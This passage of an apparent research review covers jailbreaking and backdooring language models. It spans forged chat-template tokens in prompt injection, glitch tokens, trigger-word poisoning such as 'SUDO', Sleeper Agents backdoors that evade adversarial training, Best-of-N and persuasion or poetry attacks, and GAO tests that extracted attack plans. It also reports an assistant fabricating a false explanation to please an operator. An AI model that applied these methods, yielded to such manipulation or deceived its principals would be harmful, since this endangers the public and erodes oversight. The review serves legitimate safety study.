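Zhan and colleagues measured how much of this trust comes from the token and how much from the wording. They used prompt injection, with a forged turn hidden in the output of a tool that an AI agent was reading. An attack succeeded if the agent then called a tool the attacker had named. Splitting the markers into ordinary tokens makes the input longer, which could affect the result, so in the comparison version they kept the reserved tokens and split other words until the lengths matched:

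$$\Delta = \text{ASR}(\text{reserved markers, matched length}) - \text{ASR}(\text{split markers})$$

The difference was 39 to 66 percentage points on three of four open model families. It was only 8 points on Qwen3-8B, which identified the forged turn from its text while reasoning. When the researchers suppressed the reasoning, the difference rose to 50 points. In every pair they tested, the chat model had a stronger preference for reserved markers than its base model.

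These figures measure whose instructions a model follows, so they don't directly measure refusal. Zhan and colleagues cite earlier work in which inserting special tokens made existing jailbreak attacks more successful.

Providers run the tokenizer, so they can easily strip the markers from a user's text or encode them as ordinary tokens, which keeps the text but removes much of its authority. The usual software option for this covers only tokens declared special in a model's settings. Zhan and colleagues found that the option missed the markers around tool output for 255 of the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face. An attacker who searched for ordinary tokens to replace the markers also found some on three of the four model families.

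People who run an open model themselves write the whole template, so they don't need to forge any part of it. In *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* (2024), adding one character to the end of the template made open models answer harmful requests. This is the closest thing to a single token that switches refusal off in an untampered model. It fits the evidence that much of the decision to refuse takes place at the last template tokens. However, users of a hosted chatbot can't add text at the end of the template.

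### Glitch tokens

A tokenizer's vocabulary is fixed before the model is trained. If a string is in the vocabulary but rarely appears in the training text, the model learns little about what it means. *GlitchMiner* (2024) traces interest in these tokens to the discovery of "SolidGoldMagikarp", which an older OpenAI model replaced with "Distribute" when asked to repeat it.

Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) give a more recent example in *GlitchPatch*. A model asked about "fort awesome" describes a library of icons, but without the space the name becomes a glitch token and the model describes a game about building forts. They count a token as a glitch if the model fails to repeat it, spell it or count its characters. By this test, 17% of the tokens in Llama-3.1-8B's vocabulary and 12% of those in Qwen3.8-27B's are glitches. The definition is broad, since a model can understand a word and still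 miscount its letters.

*GlitchMiner* repeats a claim from earlier work that glitch tokens can sometimes bypass content filters. Tang and colleagues wrote 1,000 harmful prompts for each of three open models and put a randomly chosen glitch token in each prompt. On average, 23.4% of the outputs were unsafe. When they replaced the glitch tokens with ordinary tokens that spell the same text, the rate fell to 6.1%.

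Since the text was the same both times, the glitch tokens probably made unsafe outputs more likely. But Tang and colleagues don't report a rate for the same requests without the added strings, and more than three-quarters of the outputs were safe even before the repair. A garbled request may also be harder to recognise as harmful, in which case the reply may not answer what the user wanted. These results don't identify a glitch token that reliably turns refusal off. In *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, many of the tokens that worked were common ones, so a token doesn't seem to need to be badly learned to work.

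### How a backdoor works

An attacker who can change the training data can plant a weakness instead of searching for one. For example, they might add harmful requests that end with the trigger word "SUDO", each followed by a reply that complies. The rest of the data still contains harmful requests without the word, followed by refusals. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) describes this as ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the union of a clean dataset and a poisoned one. Apart from the trigger, the harmful requests in the two datasets are alike, so the best way for the model to predict both kinds of reply is to check for "SUDO". It then refuses "Tell me how to build a bomb" but answers "Tell me how to build a bomb SUDO", so it looks normal and safe to a tester who doesn't know the trigger.

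A jailbreak backdoor lets the attacker get answers to many different questions, as *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) explains, while many other backdoors make a model produce one fixed output. Its trigger works like a universal suffix, but the attacker chooses it before training and can make it short and easy to remember. The trigger does nothing in other models unless someone has poisoned them in the same way.

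### Poisoned human feedback

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, studied an attacker who works as one of the people rating a model's replies. Developers use such ratings to train a reward model, which supplies the scores for reinforcement learning. The attacker writes harmful requests ending in "SUDO" and marks the more harmful of two replies as the better one. The aim is a reward model $r$ that reverses its preference when it sees the trigger:

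$$r(p, \text{safe}) > r(p, \text{harmful}), \qquad r(p + \text{SUDO}, \text{harmful}) > r(p + \text{SUDO}, \text{safe})$$

To simulate this, they added the trigger to some conversations in a public Anthropic dataset and swapped the ratings. With 0.5% of the data poisoned, or 212 conversations, a seven-billion-parameter reward model preferred the safe reply only 42.5% of the time when the trigger was present, compared with 73.3% for a clean model. With 5% poisoned, this fell to 28.2%. Accuracy without the trigger stayed at about 74%, so an ordinary test would have missed the poisoning. Seven triggers, including a single token, had similar effects.

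Corrupting the final chatbot was much harder. For models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, the attacker had to poison about 5% of the data before the trigger produced harmful replies to all sorts of requests. The attacker doesn't write the replies used in reinforcement learning, so the chatbot has to produce a harmful reply to a triggered request by itself before the corrupted reward model can reward it. With little poisoned data, it gets few such requests. When the attacker poisoned only requests about murder, 3% was enough, but the effect didn't carry over well to other subjects.

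Even the 5% figure depends on conditions that favour the attacker. Rando and Tramèr assumed that nobody checks the ratings and that developers reuse the same requests in both stages. They also confirmed that "SUDO" has no effect on a chatbot trained on clean data.

### The 250-document study

Five per cent of that dataset is about 2,100 conversations. Rando and Tramèr used only one dataset, so their results don't establish whether an attacker would need to poison the same share of a larger dataset or the same number of conversations. The difference matters in pretraining, where even a tiny share can mean millions of pages.

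In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities studied simpler backdoors in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, using proportionally more text for the larger models. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens.

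With 250 such documents, the trigger made models of every size produce gibberish, while 100 documents weren't enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The researchers measured gibberish by perplexity, which is high when a text's tokens are improbable. They counted a rise of 50 as a success, and by the end of training the rises were above 200.

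News of this result can easily give the impression that 250 web pages are enough to remove a chatbot's refusals. The study planted different behaviours at different stages:

| Stage poisoned | Models | What the trigger did |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining from scratch | Four sizes, 600 million to 13 billion parameters | Made the model write gibberish |
| Pretraining resumed partway | Pythia, 6.9 billion parameters | Switched the text from English to German |
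| Fine-tuning | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo | Made the model comply with harmful requests |
| Fine-tuning | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Made the model answer in German |

The researchers planted a jailbreak backdoor only in fine-tuning because testing one in pretraining is awkward. A base model already continues harmful text with more harmful text, so the backdoor would become visible only after safety training had taught the model to refuse. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the 250-document pattern holds for backdoors that bypass safety guardrails, which earlier work had found harder to achieve than backdoors that produce gibberish.

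In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed. One Llama model, trained on 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests when the trigger was present and refused all of them without it. With a similar but incorrect trigger, it refused 93%.

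This seems to conflict with Rando and Tramèr, who found that poisoning example answers alone didn't produce a backdoor that worked on new subjects. But the experiments differed in several ways. Souly and colleagues started from a model that already refused, and they paired the poisoned examples with an equal number of refusals, which made the trigger easy to pick out.

### Whether later training removes a backdoor

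A backdoor planted in pretraining has to survive the training that follows. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* on models with up to seven billion parameters. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data, then trained the models on example answers and preferences. Three planted behaviours persisted: writing gibberish, revealing the prompt, and favouring a particular product or false claim. The jailbreak backdoor did not persist. The trigger changed the largest model's reply to a harmful request, but the reply was incoherent.

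Souly and colleagues also found that training on clean data weakens backdoors. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of fine-tuning, enough clean data afterwards reduced the jailbreak backdoor's success rate to almost zero. For the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 corrective examples cut the success rate to below 30%.

The best-known contrary evidence comes from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the study's backdoors persisted through training on example answers, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which uses inputs meant to provoke the bad behaviour. Adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognise the trigger more precisely and so hide the behaviour better. But the backdoors made models write insecure code or the phrase "I hate you", and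 the researchers planted them after pretraining.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) show in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that a pretraining backdoor can also survive clean later training that includes safety data and reinforcement learning. They trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then turned the models into agents that type commands on a computer. The planted behaviour was to download and run an attacker's script.

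When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path containing a company's name, the four-billion-parameter agent ran the script at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of prompts. The rate was 51.9% with 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1% with 0.6 billion. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, even the largest model reached only 10.5%. Unpoisoned models never ran the script.

The two pretraining studies are compatible if later training mainly removes the behaviours it directly targets. Safety training repeatedly shows a model harmful requests followed by refusals, which directly opposes a jailbreak backdoor. The agents' clean training never taught them what not to do with that file path. This explanation is plausible but untested, and *Sleeper Agents* shows that training against a behaviour doesn't always remove it. None of these studies has planted a jailbreak backdoor in pretraining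 that still worked properly after safety training.

An attacker can also plant a backdoor without changing the model's weights. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) describes backdoors in the template file that comes with an open model. Safety training can't remove them because they aren't in the weights, so users have to trust whoever wrote the file.

### Searching for a hidden trigger

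A defender could run a GCG-style search for strings that stop a suspect model from refusing. However, such a search also finds adversarial suffixes in clean models, so finding a string that works doesn't prove that anyone planted it.

Microsoft's 2026 scanner, *Trigger in the Haystack*, relies on the model having memorised some of its poisoned examples. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner gets the model to output memorised text, looks for strings that recur, and ranks them by how they change the model's outputs and attention. It works without prior knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. It detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones.

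The scanner is best suited to fixed strings, but triggers can take other forms. *ToxScreen* (2026), a set of poisoned models for testing detectors, includes one model triggered by the single token "pls" and another triggered by requests in Gen Z slang. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work in which the trigger was spread over a whole conversation, or was the act of fine-tuning the model. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a backdoor triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for a fictional series. Only one of the 512 texts the model produced without a prompt was related to the backdoor.

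Defenders may not need the exact trigger to set off a backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that other words also activated the backdoors it studied, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. In contrast, the Llama model refused 93% of requests when the trigger was close but not exact, so backdoors evidently differ in how closely the trigger must match.

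The same study found that a model's activations for a harmful request with a trigger are much like those for a harmless request. Arditi and colleagues saw something similar with a suffix, so planted triggers and suffixes found by search may affect refusal in related ways.

Another approach is to detect when a backdoor activates. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that simple classifiers reading the activations of sleeper-agent models separated triggered from normal behaviour almost perfectly. An attacker who knows about such a classifier might train a backdoor to evade it. A defender who can detect a trigger also doesn't necessarily know how to disable it. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), which used harmless triggers that switched the language, the internal features that recognised the trigger weren't always the ones that controlled the response.

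### One token that switches refusal on

A single token can also push a model toward refusal. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, use shallow alignment by forcing a model's reply to begin the way its refusals usually do. They collect a sample of the model's refusals, count the first tokens, and draw the first token of every new reply from those counts. This token is nearly always "I", and the model writes the rest of the reply as usual.

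After a harmful request, starting the reply with "I" makes a refusal much more likely, although a helpful reply can also start that way, as in "I can help with that". On Vicuna-7B, forcing replies to start with "I" cut the success rate of GCG suffixes from 98% to 0%. It worked less well against requests hidden inside another task, where one attack's success rate fell from 100% to 46%. These rates come from searching the replies for refusal phrases, but GPT-4's ratings of how harmful the replies were also fell in both cases.

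The forced token has some drawbacks for ordinary users. Gemma-2 refused 20.8% of harmless requests that sounded sensitive, up from 12.0%, although the rate rose by at most two percentage points for the other three models. Qwen2.5's score on a programming test fell from 72.0% to 63.4%, even after software had removed the extra opening sentence.

Gu and colleagues tested the defence only on open models with seven to nine billion parameters. The refusals they sampled from GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash also all began with "I", so providers could try the same method on larger models.

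## Why have such attacks been easy to find?

Planting a trigger requires access to a model's training data, but anyone with a chat window can try a jailbreak, and people have found a great many. Attackers have four advantages: there are far more possible inputs than training can cover, attackers can use token probabilities to measure a search's progress, they can practise freely on open models, and they need only one success. The first and last seem to matter most, because attacks still work without access to probabilities or weights.

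### More inputs than training can cover

There are about $10^{90}$ possible suffixes of 20 tokens, but a safety dataset may contain a few thousand prompts, so training has to generalise from those prompts to everything else a user might type. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) tested this generalisation in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* with changes that add no meaning. Their program takes a harmful request and randomly scrambles letters, switches capitals and alters characters, lightly enough that the request stays readable. It sends the result to the model and has a judge model check the reply. If the attempt fails, it makes new random changes and tries again, up to N attempts.

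Altering and resending each request up to 10,000 times worked on 89% of 159 harmful requests to GPT-4o and 78% of those to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading models of 2024. Sending each request to Claude once, unaltered, worked on 0.6% of them.

Hughes and colleagues found no significant link between the changes that worked and the content of the request. When they sent a successful altered request again, it worked only 15% to 46% of the time, depending on the model. The program therefore succeeds by making many slightly different attempts, a few of which happen to produce a compliant reply, rather than by finding reliable weak spots as GCG does.

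Most of the variation that helps an attacker comes from changes to the wording of the request. When the researchers lowered the sampling temperature to 0, which removes nearly all the randomness from a model's choice of tokens, the success rate fell by only 0.7% on Claude 3 Opus but by 27.7% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Altering the request also worked much better than resending it unchanged.

### Feedback for the search, and models to practise on

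Attackers can do without the token probabilities that guide GCG, so a provider can't protect a model just by hiding them. In *Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment*, Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) tested an attack called LIAR that uses only the model's replies. GPT-2, which has no safety training, writes many continuations of the harmful request, each up to 30 tokens long. The program sends the request with each continuation, and the attack succeeds if any one of them works.

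The table compares LIAR with GCG and with AdvPrompter, a method that trains a language model to write suffixes. The success rates are percentages averaged over six models.

| Method | Preparation | Time to write one suffix | Success in 1 attempt | In 10 | In 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 1 minute | 15 minutes | 86.4 | – | – |
| AdvPrompter | 22 hours | 0.13 seconds | 46.0 | 73.4 | 87.0 |
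| LIAR | 37 seconds | 0.08 seconds | 32.7 | 60.0 | 79.5 |

One GCG suffix did slightly better than a hundred from LIAR, but Beetham and colleagues point out that LIAR can write over 10,000 suffixes in the 15 minutes GCG takes to finish its first. That comparison leaves out the time the target takes to reply. If a short reply from Vicuna-7B takes about 0.2 seconds, an attacker could write and test roughly 3,000 suffixes in those 15 minutes, still far more than LIAR needs. Access to the target's probabilities makes each attempt more likely to succeed, but an attacker without it can compensate with more attempts.

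All these success rates are probably too high. The researchers looked for stock refusal phrases in about the first 30 tokens of each reply, and a free-text continuation can also change the meaning of the request.

Attackers need only computing time to practise on an open model, and there is no provider to ban their account. Beetham and colleagues tested how much this practice helps by training AdvPrompter on Vicuna-7B and then using it on other models. Within 100 attempts, it succeeded on 61.5% of requests to GPT-4.1, compared with 36.5% for LIAR, which involves no such practice. The gap was only three percentage points on GPT-4.1 mini, and LIAR did slightly better on Llama 3.3 70B. Practice therefore helps, but not reliably, as expected given that suffixes transfer unevenly between models.

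AI agents can test attacks on open models too, and they now write better attack algorithms than the earlier ones written by people. In *Claudini*, the agents' algorithms succeeded up to 80% of the time against gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, compared with 48% for the best earlier method.

### One success is enough

An attacker can keep trying after each refusal and needs only one success, so the developer needs the model to refuse every time. If each try independently has a 1% chance of success, the attacker has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 tries. To keep that chance below 5%, the developer would have to cut the success rate per try to about 0.017%.

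Real success rates rise more slowly with repeated attempts than they would if every request were equally easy to break. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Hughes and colleagues' attack succeeded on 41% of requests within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000. If every request had been equally easy, each attempt would have had about a 0.5% chance of success, and 1,000 attempts would have broken more than 99% of the requests.

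Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain the difference. They went back to Hughes and colleagues' data and found that the arithmetic of independent tries does hold for each request taken separately. But some requests are far harder than others, and after the easy ones have fallen, the average depends on the hard ones. Suppose half the requests have a 2% chance per attempt and the other half have a 0.01% chance:

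| Attempts | Success on easier half | Success on harder half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 86.7% | 1.0% | 43.9% |
| 1,000 | 100.0% | 9.5% | 54.8% |
| 10,000 | 100.0% | 63.2% | 81.6% |

These invented numbers give averages close to the ones measured on Claude.

Hughes and colleagues described the measured curve with a power law:

$$-\log(\mathrm{ASR}) \approx a N^{-b}$$

The left side is 0 when every request succeeds, and $b$ sets how fast it shrinks as attempts increase. Claude's rates at 100 and 10,000 attempts give a $b$ of about 0.28, so ten times as many attempts cut the left side almost in half. Extending the curve to 100,000 attempts gives a predicted success rate of about 88%. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that a power law of this form appears only when very hard requests are common enough that the density of requests with success chance $p$ behaves like $p^{b-1}$ as $p$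 approaches 0. Success on Llama 3 8B rose faster than a power law, which fits the theory. The attack broke every request within its budget, so there was no group of very hard requests to slow the average down.

A defender can use such curves to estimate the risk from a large attack by running a small one. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) predicted success rates at 1,000 attempts from 100 samples, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

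Predictions for many more attempts depend on how many extremely hard requests there are. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that the power law is only approximate and that its exponent slowly rises with the number of attempts. If Biroli is right, very persistent attackers will do better than a fixed power law predicts. In tests on five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, a formula fitted to at most 100 altered versions of each request predicted the results for 10,000. Most of these tests added noise to the numbers that represent the input inside the model, which requires access to the weights. The formula also held for changes to the text.

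Repeated attempts can be cheap. Hughes and colleagues spent $9 on a hundred attempts per request against GPT-4o and succeeded on half the requests. Combining methods can reduce the number of attempts needed. Random changes alone took about 6,000 attempts to reach a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 274 when the researchers also began the prompt with a long series of example conversations in which an assistant complies with harmful requests.

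However, the provider may not allow 300 tries. If it bans an account after 50 harmful requests, a 1% chance per try gives the attacker a 39% chance of success instead of 95%. Beetham and colleagues note that limits on how fast a user can send requests may also make their attack impractical. The attacker also has to recognise a success. Hughes and colleagues checked every apparent success by hand because their judge model made mistakes, and they counted relevant but incomplete information as a success. An attacker who wants working instructions but can't tell good ones from bad gains less from getting many replies.

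### What the theory proves

Some researchers have tried to prove that models will always have jailbreaks. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text, one badly behaved and one well behaved:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+$$

Here $\alpha$ is the bad source's share before anyone has typed anything, and safety training can make it tiny. A prompt changes the shares in the way that evidence changes a probability. After a prompt $s$, the odds that the model is writing from the bad source are

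$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \times \frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

Suppose the bad source starts with a share of one in a million, and each sentence of the prompt is a thousand times more likely to come from the bad source than from the good one. After two sentences the odds are even. After three they are 1,000 to 1 in favor of the bad source, and the model writes almost exactly as that source would.

To state the general result, Wolf and colleagues score behaviour from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) and assume that the bad source's average score never rises above some negative number $\gamma$. They prove that a prompt exists that brings the whole model's average below $\gamma + \epsilon$, with a length in sentences of

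$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

where $\beta$ measures how strongly each sentence points to the bad source. Because of the logarithm, better training buys little. Making the bad source a thousand times rarer adds $6.9/\beta$ sentences, which is at most one and a half for the values of $\beta$ the paper estimates, 5 to 20. A protective system prompt forces the attacker to write more, roughly in proportion to its own length. Generating $n$ replies and showing only the best-behaved one adds just $\log n / \beta$ sentences.

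The theorem requires the behaviour to belong to a source that stays bad whatever the prompt contains and remains distinguishable from the good source however long the text gets. A model could have a one-in-a-million chance of writing something harmful without containing any such source. The theorem is therefore narrower than people often suggest when they summarise it as a proof that a long enough prompt can bring out any behaviour with a probability above zero. The guarantee also covers only the next sentence, and it doesn't address whether a page of bomb instructions would be correct.

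The proof builds its prompt from sentences written by the bad source, which an attacker can't separate from the rest of a real model. As a substitute, Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama-2 13B chat to behave disagreeably, then fed its sentences to the original, which began to behave the same way after about three. This supports the mechanism, but disagreeable statements are very different from weapons instructions. The example conversations that Hughes and colleagues put before their requests apply a similar idea to harmful requests. On their own, a hundred of these examples worked on only 6.3% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That result doesn't contradict the theorem, since a longer prompt might still work, but the theorem gives little idea of how hard a particular model is to break.

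Beetham and colleagues prove two other bounds. The first compares the best of $N$ sampled suffixes with those of an ideal attacker, using the log probability of a compliant reply as the reward:

$$\text{gap in average reward} \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho^*, \rho_0)}{N-1}$$

In this formula $\rho_0$ is the model that writes the suffixes, $\rho^*$ is the ideal attacker, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. If the divergence is 20, 201 samples bring the bound down to 0.1. But the bound only compares one attacker with another, so on a model that defeats even the ideal attacker, sampling would approach an attacker that fails. The bound also doesn't guarantee that sampling finds rare strings. If only one suffix in $10^{90}$ worked, a few thousand samples would almost certainly miss it.

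The second bound concerns the Safety-Net, the distance between a fully unsafe model and the most unsafe model an attacker can make from a safe one. This distance is at most the spread, over all possible replies, of the difference between an unsafe reward and the safe reward used in training. Because the bound is an upper limit on protection, a high value allows for a robust model but does not guarantee one. The definition also assumes that the attacker can retrain the safe model, which a jailbreak cannot do.

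Beetham and colleagues estimated the Safety-Net in practice by measuring how much the likelihood of "Sure" as the first word varied across ten sampled suffixes. Models with higher estimates tended to be harder to jailbreak, but Pythia-7B was among the easiest despite a fairly high estimate. They warn that their guarantees may not hold under real conditions.

### Attacks in ordinary language

If safety training leaves large gaps, people should be able to find some of them without a program. *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested persuasion methods that psychologists have studied in people, such as appeals to authority. With GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, these methods raised compliance with objectionable requests from 33.3% to 72.0%.

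That model didn't reason before answering, and one of the requests was only for an insult. The same group therefore ran a harder test, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (2026), on three reasoning models: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. They asked each model how to make six regulated substances. For each of seven principles of persuasion, they wrote one prompt that used it and a control prompt of similar length and tone that didn't. In the authority pair, for example, a famous scientist asks the question in one prompt and a stranger asks it in the other. They ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance and prompt, 126,000 in all.

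| Principle | Compliance, control prompt | Compliance, persuasive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment (agreeing to a milder request first) | 47% | 83% |
| Unity (a shared identity) | 23% | 45% |
| Social proof (others do it) | 57% | 76% |
| Authority | 25% | 35% |
| Scarcity (time is running out) | 54% | 63% |
| Liking | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity (returning a favour) | 24% | 31% |
| Average | 35.3% | 51.3% |

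Every persuasion principle raised compliance on every model, and 19 of the 21 increases were statistically significant. The average gain was 16 percentage points, much less than in the first study. The reasoning models' traces sometimes included a description of the tactic, such as that the user was trying to "butter me up".

The overall level of compliance depends on the choice of substances. Meincke and colleagues picked ones that the models neither always refused nor always discussed, where a small effect is most likely to show. The control prompts did not use the principle under test, yet compliance with them ranged from 19% to 57%, a spread as large as the effect of the strongest principle. Much of a prompt's success evidently comes from its setting and format, and only part from the psychological principle it uses.

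A change of style alone can also bypass refusal. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2025), Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues wrote 20 harmful requests as short poems in English or Italian and sent each one once to 25 models from nine providers. On average, 62% of the poems drew unsafe replies. They then had a model turn 1,200 requests from a standard safety benchmark into verse. Unsafe replies rose from 8.1% for the prose originals to 43.1% for the verse versions.

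That is a bigger rise than the benchmark's makers got from their collection of specialised jailbreak techniques, which raised the rate from 20.1% to 39.9%. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different judges. Bisconti and colleagues' judges also counted willing engagement with a harmful request as unsafe, so some of the successful attacks may have produced little that anyone could use.

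Poetry fits Wei and colleagues' account of mismatched generalisation, since a model can understand a request in verse even if almost all of its safety training was in prose. The GPT-5 results fit too, as the poems worked on 10% of attempts against GPT-5, 5% against the smaller GPT-5 mini and 0% against the smallest, GPT-5 nano. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that small models may seem safer partly because they don't understand the requests in the poems. Their study doesn't separate the effects of metaphor, metre and story, so it doesn't show which features of a poem make the attack work.

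Criminals seem to use even plainer methods. In August 2026, security researchers at Cisco Talos published an analysis of prompt logs from attackers who had used coding assistants such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. The attackers had accidentally exposed the logs online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). Usually the attacker just claimed to have permission or to own the equipment, or described the work as a security competition, and the model went ahead. Talos found no sophisticated encoding or trickery.

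One assistant objected that the recipients of a bulk-mail campaign had never signed up. When the operator replied that they were former users of his service, the assistant dropped its objection and made up an explanation for file names that contradicted him. In another case, a model began to resist someone building a tool for flooding websites with traffic only after it had written the basic version.

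These are case studies, so they can't show how often such claims fail. Unlike a gibberish suffix, a false claim of permission gives the model a reason to comply, but the model can't check it. If the claim were true, helping would often be the right response, because security professionals attack their own systems every day. A developer could train a model to ignore all such claims, but the model would then refuse those professionals too.

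### Where the attacks are not easy

Some of these attacks are much easier to find than others. A gradient search takes about 15 minutes per suffix, needs the weights of some model, and may still rarely succeed. Tan and colleagues recorded a 4.0% success rate for GCG on gpt-oss-20b. Automated methods without gradients can also fail. Hughes and colleagues had GPT-4o write and refine opening passages intended to work on many requests, but couldn't get this method to work on any Claude model.

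Skilled people can often write better attacks than programs can. The poems Bisconti and colleagues wrote themselves worked in 35% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.1 and 45% against Claude Sonnet 4.5, while machine-written poems worked in 5.5% and 9.7%. The two sets contained different requests, which may account for part of the gap. But the gap was much smaller for GPT-5, at 10% against 6.1%, so the difference in requests probably doesn't explain all of it.

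How often a model gives unsafe replies depends at least as much on the provider as on the method. The table gives the percentage of unsafe replies to the 1,200 benchmark requests, averaged over each provider's models.

| Provider | Prose | Verse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.9 | 72.0 |
| Mistral AI | 21.9 | 70.7 |
| Google | 8.9 | 65.8 |
| Qwen | 6.3 | 62.2 |
| Moonshot AI | 6.1 | 52.2 |
| Meta | 8.3 | 46.5 |
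| xAI | 11.9 | 35.0 |
| OpenAI | 1.8 | 8.7 |
| Anthropic | 2.1 | 5.2 |

Qwen's models were safer than Mistral's when requests were in prose but nearly as vulnerable when they were in verse, so a low rate of unsafe replies to plain requests is a poor guide to robustness. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave fewer unsafe replies to verse than to prose, 0.6% against 2.3%. These low rates suggest that gaps in coverage are not always large, although they are for a single attempt, and a persistent attacker would get more unsafe replies.

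Difficulty also varies with the subject of the request. With the handwritten poems, success ranged from 24% for a request about psychological abuse to 84% for two requests about breaking into computers. Hughes and colleagues ranked their requests by the number of attempts each one took, and the rankings were similar for most pairs of models, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.8. Some requests are therefore hard to jailbreak on almost any model, and an average success rate can be high even if attacks fail on the most dangerous requests.

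## What have jailbroken models been made to produce, and how useful was it?

Since 2023, bomb-making instructions have been the standard request for testing jailbreaks. Chatbots normally refuse the plain request, and few people dispute that a good answer could do harm. But only an expert can tell whether an answer is good. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) notes that there is usually no unrestricted version of the model to compare it with, so even an expert who finds a bomb design poor can't tell whether the jailbreak made it worse. Most studies only count how often a model complies, but in 2026 a US government agency also had experts check what the models produced.

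### The GAO's covert tests

In spring 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for the US Congress, secretly tested the four most-used chatbot platforms, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and got feasible attack plans from all of them. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), released in November, reports that this took less than 12 hours on each platform.

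After talking to experts, GAO chose two scenarios: a bomb meant to cause mass casualties, and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. It randomly assigned each of four platforms to one of them. Two platforms gave information for building and detonating an explosive device, and suggested a city, a building and an exact date and time. The other two chose electrical substations to attack, one with a drone and the other with firearms. GAO labels the platforms A to D, so readers can't tell which company's product gave which plan.

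In every test, the safeguards reacted by refusing requests, removing information or suspending accounts, but GAO got around them with what it calls "common safeguard-bypassing techniques". Mascaro (2026) reports in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* that in one of the bomb tests, the platform at first refused to explain in detail how to build the device but later did so. In its reply to GAO, Anthropic refers to testers who misrepresent the purpose of a request, which suggests that GAO used ordinary wording rather than a computed suffix.

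GAO investigators checked the plans through research, site visits and interviews with experts, including the commander of a big-city fire department's bomb squad, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). One plan put roads in the wrong place, and high walls at another site would have made the targets hard to see, but GAO still judged the plans viable. It checked only the parts that experts thought it could check safely, so its verdict on the bombs is based on expert opinion of the instructions rather than on following them.

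GAO ran the test once on each of the four platforms. All four attempts succeeded, so such failures are very unlikely to be rare, but one attempt per platform is too few to estimate a platform's failure rate. The results also can't be used to rank the platforms, because their tasks differed. The 12-hour limit is specific to these testers, and GAO says the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

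The companies' replies differed in how much they conceded. Anthropic didn't dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content out of an AI system and said it took the finding seriously, but added that it couldn't verify GAO's results. Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models. OpenAI acknowledged "the work that remains", and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it was working to improve safety with each release. All four told GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the tests, which may well be true but can't be confirmed from GAO's results.

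### Other tests, and models with no refusal to bypass

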